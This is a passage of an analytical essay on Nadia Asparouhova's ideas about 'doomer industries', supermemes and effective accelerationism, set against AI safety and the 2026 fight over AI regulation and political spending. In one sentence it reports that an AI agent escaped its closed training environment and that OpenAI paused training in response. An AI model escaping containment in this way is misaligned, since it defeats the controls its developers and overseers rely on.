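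Asparouhova mostly respects this distinction. She doesn't think anyone is deliberately inventing a disaster 30 years off, only that the coincidence reveals something about "our underlying collective psychology". At the end of the essay she goes further: she asks how two apocalypses could happen at once, suggests taking them figuratively, and concludes that even the end of humanity is "a subjective experience".

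The puzzle disappears if the disasters are possibilities rather than certainties. Someone can consistently believe that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI and a 5% chance from an engineered virus. The essay doesn't examine the facts about AI that determine whether it could kill everyone.

### Hope among insiders

Asparouhova uses "doomer" to mean someone who has given up hope, while AI safety's opponents now use the word more broadly. She expected to find many doomers in climate work but found few. In her account, the media, anxious outsiders and some activists sustain the fear, while people with practical programmes do most of the work. She places scientists and engineers at the centre of the field, and thinks they would be there whether or not climate was fashionable.

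She divided these workers into incumbents and switchers. Incumbents are specialists who follow their curiosity and rarely mention the climate crisis. Switchers come from tech, finance or consulting, want a more meaningful career, and usually apply the skills they already have. One switcher, Jason Jacobs, had sold the running app Runkeeper and talked himself into starting another consumer company before he realised he missed a sense of purpose.

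Her evidence that the same hopefulness exists outside climate is an anecdote from Anders Sandberg, who researches global catastrophic risk. In a conversation about the end of the world, Sandberg and another person who worked on it were fairly optimistic, while everyone else was gloomy. Asparouhova finds this natural, since few people would take such a job if they thought it was hopeless.

That explanation also limits what outsiders can learn from insiders' optimism. If people who despair stay away or leave, those who remain will be hopeful however great the danger is. The pattern has exceptions, though. Asparouhova describes three of her seven climate tribes as pessimistic, including environmentalists, who include established groups such as the Sierra Club. In AI safety, Yudkowsky kept working after declaring survival unattainable.

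Data from the Forecasting Research Institute, which cover more people, fit Sandberg's story. The institute found that 57.5% of its experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But these are experts on AI and its effects in general, and many don't work on its dangers.

### Saving the world as a job

Asparouhova thinks doomer industries also meet a need for meaning. She quotes the nuclear advocate Michael Shellenberger, who thinks people shifted their fears of apocalypse from nuclear weapons to the climate when the Cold War ended. On this view, working to prevent a disaster gives people in a peaceful and secular society the common purpose that others once found in a war effort. She writes that improving the world is no longer enough, and that people "need to save the world" to get the same high from their work.

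She dates the change in the climate field to 2018. In Yale University surveys, the share of American adults who were "alarmed" about climate change rose from 18% in 2017 to 33% in 2021. She suspects that social media and political polarisation contributed, but does not pursue the idea.

AI safety doesn't fit this timing very well. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, and MIRI was working on the dangers of AI long before 2018. Social media may help explain why the field later grew, but not why it began.

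### Schools and tribes

Asparouhova argues that over four decades, climate went from a scientific subject to a public crusade and then split into tribes. The seven tribes she names are energy maximalists, climate urbanists, climate technologists, eco-globalists, environmentalists, neopastoralists and doomers. They disagree about values as well as methods. Energy maximalists want enough cheap energy that nobody has to ration it, while eco-globalists want regulation and targets to limit its use. Some see the other tribes as more harmful than climate change deniers. She welcomes the variety because newcomers can look for a tribe that shares their values.

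AI safety has become more varied too. Much of the early work came from philosophers at the Future of Humanity Institute and mathematicians at MIRI. In 2024 the institute closed and MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. By then most technical researchers were studying existing AI models. Some try to explain what happens inside a model (interpretability), some test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), and others look for safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get around them (AI control). Policy has become another large branch of the field.

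Most of these branches are specialities rather than tribes, so a researcher can move from interpretability to evaluations without changing any values. An energy maximalist who joined the environmentalists, by contrast, would have to give up the belief that economic growth is good.

The quarrel over AI companies is closer to what she found in climate. Some people in AI safety want to stop the companies from building more powerful systems, and others work for them. Kokotajlo complains that the field is too cozy with the companies, while Leicht fears that a clumsy mass campaign would damage the field. Both are insiders who see other insiders as a threat to the cause.

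But AI safety has divided at an earlier stage than climate did. By Asparouhova's account, climate advocates had already won the public's attention when their field broke up into tribes, while AI safety is still trying to win it.

Asparouhova also expected tribes to have separate sources of money, so that one could falter while another thrived. Most of AI safety's branches relied for years on the same few donors. Governments began to change that in 2023, when Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on the safety of advanced AI.

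### Competition between causes

Asparouhova thinks doomer industries can coexist if they draw on different people and donors, but compete when these overlap. In a footnote to *Mapping out the tribes of climate*, she writes that it is "probably no accident" that EA consistently undervalues climate, given how much EA has already devoted to AI safety. She also guesses that population decline could draw talent and money away from longevity research, because it is more urgent and offers more to sell and debate.

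Asparouhova only suggests this in a footnote, and EA's own method offers a simpler explanation. Effective altruists ask where extra help would do the most good, and a crowded field usually needs it less. Asparouhova reports that climate technology received 14% of venture capital in 2021. An effective altruist with no attachment to AI safety could choose a cause other than climate for that reason.

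*On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats* makes a related argument about worry instead of money. It draws on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". The story of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, is so gripping that people may worry too much about AI and too little about climate change. But Extinction Rebellion, which Asparouhova puts in her doomer tribe, has protested about both.

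### Supermemes

She returned to the subject in her book *Antimemetics* (2025), which sorts ideas by how easily they spread and how much they matter. Memes spread easily but matter little, while antimemes, such as writing a will, matter a great deal but do not spread easily because people find them dull, taboo or painful. Supermemes spread fast and seem very important. In a passage that Benjamin Congdon quotes in a review, Asparouhova compares them to black holes and describes a "strange inability to forget" them. In another passage, quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2025), she calls them "intellectual sinkholes" that leave a community little attention for anything else.

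Asparouhova's examples of supermemes include AI risk. In Lux Capital's *Nadia Asparouhova on Antimemetics*, an interview from shortly before her book came out, she named existential threats from AI alongside the climate crisis and population decline. Shivar's *Antimemetics by Nadia Asparouhova* also lists AI risk among the book's supermemes. Asparouhova's description of a supermeme closely resembles the shared disaster of a doomer industry. It appeals to a deeply held value, has no fixed date and would affect the whole world, so people keep thinking about it for fear of being wrong.

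Asparouhova is more critical in the interview than in the climate essay. She said that supermemes feel productive to the people caught up in them, but that she would ask what those people are actually accomplishing. She suggested choosing a specific goal with a clear end, as the US government did with Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. AI safety can set such goals, for example a test that a model must pass before release, but reaching one would not settle whether the next model was safe.

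Asparouhova held these views with "medium confidence". She allowed that some supermemes contain truth, and that people may simply need causes to live for. In an August 2025 post in her newsletter, *Monomythical*, she objected to treating the spread of memes as a complete explanation of why people do what they do.

*Anti-memes*, an essay on LessWrong, takes almost the opposite view of AI risk. It presents the idea that the world could really end as one that people push away. One of its examples is Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In 2022 he argued that even people in the field did not take the possibility of failure seriously enough. Two years later he admitted that he still had not fully absorbed the idea that AI might cause human extinction in his lifetime.

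On Asparouhova's account, both views can be right, because the spread of an idea depends on the network and on what each listener resists. On LessWrong, AI risk behaves like a supermeme. The wider public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, and treats the risk more like something people put off, such as writing a will.

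## AI safety against accelerationism and other tech ideologies

Most of the public puts the danger of AI out of mind, but some technologists oppose the people who warn about it. Asparouhova wrote about these technologists in "Tech Strikes Back", her New Atlantis essay, which also likened tech's early support for AI safety to patronage of the arts. They call their ideology effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism (EA). Its followers want faster technological development and see AI safety and EA as adversaries. Many of them don't work on AI, so she looked for the ideology's appeal in how the whole tech industry had come to see itself.

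### Technologists who fear their own work

Asparouhova first describes AI safety as a small field that people in tech tolerated, in which few people were building AI systems. Its main forum, LessWrong, grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. After ChatGPT's release, this subculture became publicly identified with the controversy over AI.

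Two public statements in 2023 showed that worry about AI's dangers had spread to people building it. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that warned of the "risk of extinction from AI".

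Asparouhova finds it strange that technologists are so cautious about AI "before any demonstrable harm has been done". She contrasts this with a pattern the scholar Carlota Perez described in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). Technologists develop a breakthrough for decades, and at first it goes largely unnoticed. Investors then take over, and a public frenzy ends in a bubble and a crash. Society reflects on the technology and absorbs it into its norms only after the crash. Perez's cycle takes about fifty years, but Asparouhova sees shorter versions in cloud computing, smartphones and cryptocurrency. Each time, technologists advocated for the new technology. Cryptographers, for example, fought American export controls that treated their code as a munition.

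Perez's pattern is about investment and adoption, so it doesn't rule out people worrying about a technology early, as scientists have done several times. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the American atomic bomb project argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, although nobody had shown that the experiments had harmed anyone. At the Asilomar conference in California the next year, they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier.

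Those scientists mostly worked for universities and governments, and the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1975. So she is right about a narrower point, that people with a large commercial stake in a technology rarely ask for limits on it. But AI developers' caution was less sudden than she suggests. OpenAI's founders gave fear of dangerous AI as one reason for starting it in 2015, and several of its staff later left to found Anthropic, partly over safety.

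### Why they might worry

Asparouhova offers three possible reasons for large AI companies' caution and does not choose among them. The companies may be acting strategically. Some onlookers suspect them of seeking regulatory capture, meaning control over the rules meant to restrain them. Their leaders had also watched social media executives suffer for being brash with politicians.

Asparouhova suspects that technologists more widely tend to turn social problems into formal ones. She thinks AI's risks are especially frightening to people who would rather predict human behaviour with mathematics than from experience. Such people also enjoy designing theoretical systems of governance. Finally, she suggests that people in tech want to feel important. Venture capital funding had crashed from its 2022 peak, and a need for regulation would imply that the industry still mattered.

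She leaves out the possibility that the worry is well founded. Anyone who believed that a technology could kill everybody would have to ask for limits before the harm, because nobody could ask afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. This unsolved problem is some technical reason for caution, independent of lobbying or vanity, though it doesn't make a catastrophe likely.

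A proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, can be used to test all these explanations. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

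OpenAI argues that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. A company that cared only about its market position could make this argument, but so could one that was truly afraid of AI, since stopping alone would let a rival take the lead.

Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its motives than its statements. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he also delayed the first stage of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. These delays suggest that worry about AI affects the companies'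 decisions, but a delay of weeks is a small sacrifice, and OpenAI is the only source for the claim that its pause hurt its competitive position.

Brockman's political giving is the best evidence for the strategic explanation. He was among the first donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting, but pointed to what OpenAI's executives were doing through the fund. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, which shows that motives can differ within a company.

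Altman and Brockman's plan clearly shows the habit of formalising, because it would measure how far machines may surpass people with a single score, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". But they would let society decide how large the gap should be, and they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The wish to feel important fits the proposal worst. Asparouhova connected that wish with a slump, but by 2026 OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and hardly needed regulators to prove its importance.

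The caution of 2026 is also less of an anomaly than the caution of 2023, because companies now have incidents of their own to react to. OpenAI's proposal resembles the rules biologists set at Asilomar in that both tie what researchers can do to the precautions they take. But the proposal has no enforcer, whereas the US National Institutes of Health soon enforced the biologists' rules by making them a condition of its grants.

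### An ideology for frustrated engineers

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the open letter. e/acc therefore can't have begun as a reaction to alarm over ChatGPT, though that alarm may explain why it spread.

Asparouhova traces the beginnings of effective accelerationism to engineers at the largest tech companies. Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, was a theoretical physicist who had joined one of these companies to work on machine learning. Early in the pandemic, while he still worked there, he and other engineers began talking late at night on Twitter, using pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Jezos thought the industry had taught them to hate themselves, and he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". He quit after three years at the company, complaining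 that such companies select for "pure status-seekers rather than builders". He sold his car, moved in with his parents and took out a loan to start his own company, for which he bought $100,000 worth of graphics processors.

Much of this story comes from Jezos, and it is flattering. Still, it explains why people with no connection to AI put "e/acc" next to their names, which a quarrel about AI can't explain. They did it because they were tired of being ashamed of tech.

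Two of e/acc's founders, Jezos and another known as Bayeslord, have repeatedly supported efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable work, but also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". They may agree with AI safety less than this support suggests. Engineers usually make a product reliable by watching it fail and fixing it, which suits e/acc's belief in learning by doing, but many people in AI safety fear a failure that nobody would get the chance to fix.

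Asparouhova calls e/acc a "cultural mirror" that reflects a change of mood among many kinds of builders. It is clearer about what it opposes than what it wants, and has no agenda. She thinks its founders are sometimes juvenile and that their love of memes obscures what they have to say.

Asparouhova sympathizes with the accelerationists' mood. She describes the worry about AI as a "moral panic" from within, and ends by calling the change in tech culture that e/acc represents "long overdue". She likes their confidence more than their doctrine, and she doesn't argue that AI is safe.

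### The factions after the backlash

Asparouhova explains the change of mood with a distinction from Peter Thiel's book *Zero to One* (2014). A definite optimist has a vision of a better future and works to bring it about, while an indefinite optimist expects the future to be better without knowing how. In her view, people in tech were indefinite optimists in the early 2010s, when founders assumed that software would improve any industry it touched.

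The public's anger after the 2016 presidential election ended that assumption, and people in tech drew different lessons from it:

- Tech ethicists regretted the harm they thought their products had done. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, campaigned against social media and later joined the alarm about AI.
- The New Right blamed a managerial class that had lost its moral purpose. Thiel and others backed anti-establishment candidates such as J. D. Vance.
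- Progress studies blamed America for no longer valuing innovation. A related movement, abundance, concentrates on removing obstacles to housing, clean energy and research.
- Others turned to San Francisco's local politics. Garry Tan, head of the startup programme Y Combinator, organised recall campaigns and supported GrowSF, a group that backs candidates for city office.

Asparouhova thinks these factions all take a definite approach. She illustrates the change by contrasting GrowSF, which wants homeless shelters and subway tunnels, with Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company that planned a district full of sensors in Toronto but never built it.

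Neither AI safety nor e/acc fits neatly among them. AI safety is older than the backlash, though the tech ethicists were natural allies for it after 2022. It is definite in Thiel's sense, since its members work on particular tests, safeguards and laws, but they mostly plan to avoid a disaster. E/acc is optimistic but has no plan. One follower told others to "just build" and added that "existence will take care of the rest", which is almost pure indefinite optimism. Asparouhova concedes that e/acc lacks the roadmap definite optimists need, but she does not acknowledge that this leaves AI safety closer to her ideal, at least on planning, than the movement she welcomes.

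She had earlier divided tech into two sides in *Silicon Valley's Civil War* (Tablet, 2023), which she describes on her website, nadia.xyz, as an essay about the clash between tech's "counterelites" and existing institutions. The established "Davos" elite is the older generation of finance and early tech wealth, and she groups EA with it. Newer figures such as Thiel, Musk and Andreessen oppose it.

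That essay appeared two months after the open letter, but the quarrel over AI in its opening pages is about fairness. Reid Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar, the founders of LinkedIn and eBay, had pledged $27 million to make AI serve social values, while Andreessen complained that companies were training it on a "woke mind virus". Fear of AI is found in both of her elites. EA is on the Davos side, but Musk, who signed the letter asking for a pause, belongs to her counterelite.

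By 2025 she was again describing many factions. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (American Affairs, 2025) draws on a meeting that she and her collaborator Tim Hwang held just before the 2024 election. It expands her earlier list with American dynamism, which wants to revive industry and defence, and the network state, a proposal for new countries that begin online. It describes EA as "a carryover from the early 2010s". The list omits e/acc and AI safety, although she mentions AI as a subject tech leaders openly fight about.

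The essay's main revision is to the description of Silicon Valley as libertarian, which critics have used since the 1990s. Asparouhova cites a 2017 survey in which only 24% of tech elites wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Tech leaders did dislike many regulations, but she thinks they want a state that can build things. She calls their outlook more "Hamiltonian" than "Jeffersonian", after Alexander Hamilton, who favoured a strong national government. She adds that effective altruists tend to cooperate with government and believe that it basically works.

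Nathan Schneider sees more continuity. In *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (2025), he compares the tech executives at Donald Trump's second inauguration with *Wired* magazine's 1995 cover of Newt Gingrich, then Republican Speaker of the House.

Asparouhova is also warier of optimism than she was in 2024. She writes that if tech can't agree on a coherent vision, its attitudes could look like "a form of nihilism masked as blind techno-optimism". She is describing tech in general, but the criticism would apply especially to a movement that had no agenda.

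### Accelerationism acquires a lobby

In Asparouhova's model, an ideology needs an agenda and a funder to get things done, and in 2024 e/acc had no agenda. Since then, the broader accelerationist side has acquired both. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections. It began with more than $100 million from Brockman, the investor Ron Conway and Andreessen's venture capital firm. According to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), its donors want a single federal AI law to override state laws, and argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

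Andreessen connects the lobby with e/acc, which he endorsed early. The lobby's programme is a real change from 2022, when Asparouhova found that his "It's Time to Build" effort had money but no clear agenda. But e/acc began as a revolt by engineers against large companies, and the president of one of the most powerful AI companies helped pay for the lobby. Its programme does not address the engineers' complaints about bureaucracy and status-seeking.

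AI safety's supporters set up a rival network, Public First, within months, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Using campaign finance records, Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on a single Democratic candidate in New York, Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

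Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered in the November general election. Gage counts $27.9 million spent by the accelerationist side over the whole campaign and $44.4 million by groups that favour tighter rules. The results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives and most of the Republicans that Public First backed lost too. But they do show that accelerationists can no longer present themselves as outsiders facing a richer establishment, or AI safety as a field with no political money.

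Some of the strongest opposition to the industry came from outside both camps. Gage identifies six factions in AI politics, including "AI populists", whose backers include teachers' unions, and "MAGA populists" on the right. The AI populists object less to the technology than to who controls it. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Asparouhova's factions all began inside tech, so they don't include these opponents.

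### One ideology or two

Other critics see less difference between AI safety and accelerationism than either side does. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these are beliefs in enhancing human beings, spreading new kinds of minds through space, creating superhuman intelligence, reasoning better, doing the most good and giving great weight to the distant future. In *Émile Torres in conversation with R.U. Sirius* (Torres and Sirius, 2023), Torres presents them as a connected "bundle" that many of the richest people in tech have taken up. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen, who thinks delay causes deaths.

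Maréchal (2026) makes a similar criticism of the "cult of AI" in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, objecting that such beliefs now support enormous investments, as in SpaceX's pitch to its shareholders, while the stranger ones go undiscussed.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts part of this. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions most people would find surprising: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats would likewise look similar to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and equal laws. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to enhance human beings or settle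 space.

Asparouhova sorts people by their communities, moods and enemies, so she can explain why technologists with similar assumptions attack each other. She says less about the assumptions themselves. Torres and Gebru's approach shows newcomers more clearly what both sides take for granted, but it is a poor guide to what either will do, just as a shared belief in elections doesn't predict how Republicans and Democrats will vote on taxes.

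Neither method can establish whether AI is dangerous. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about that factual question, and hardly at all about philosophy. Whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they believe AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years.
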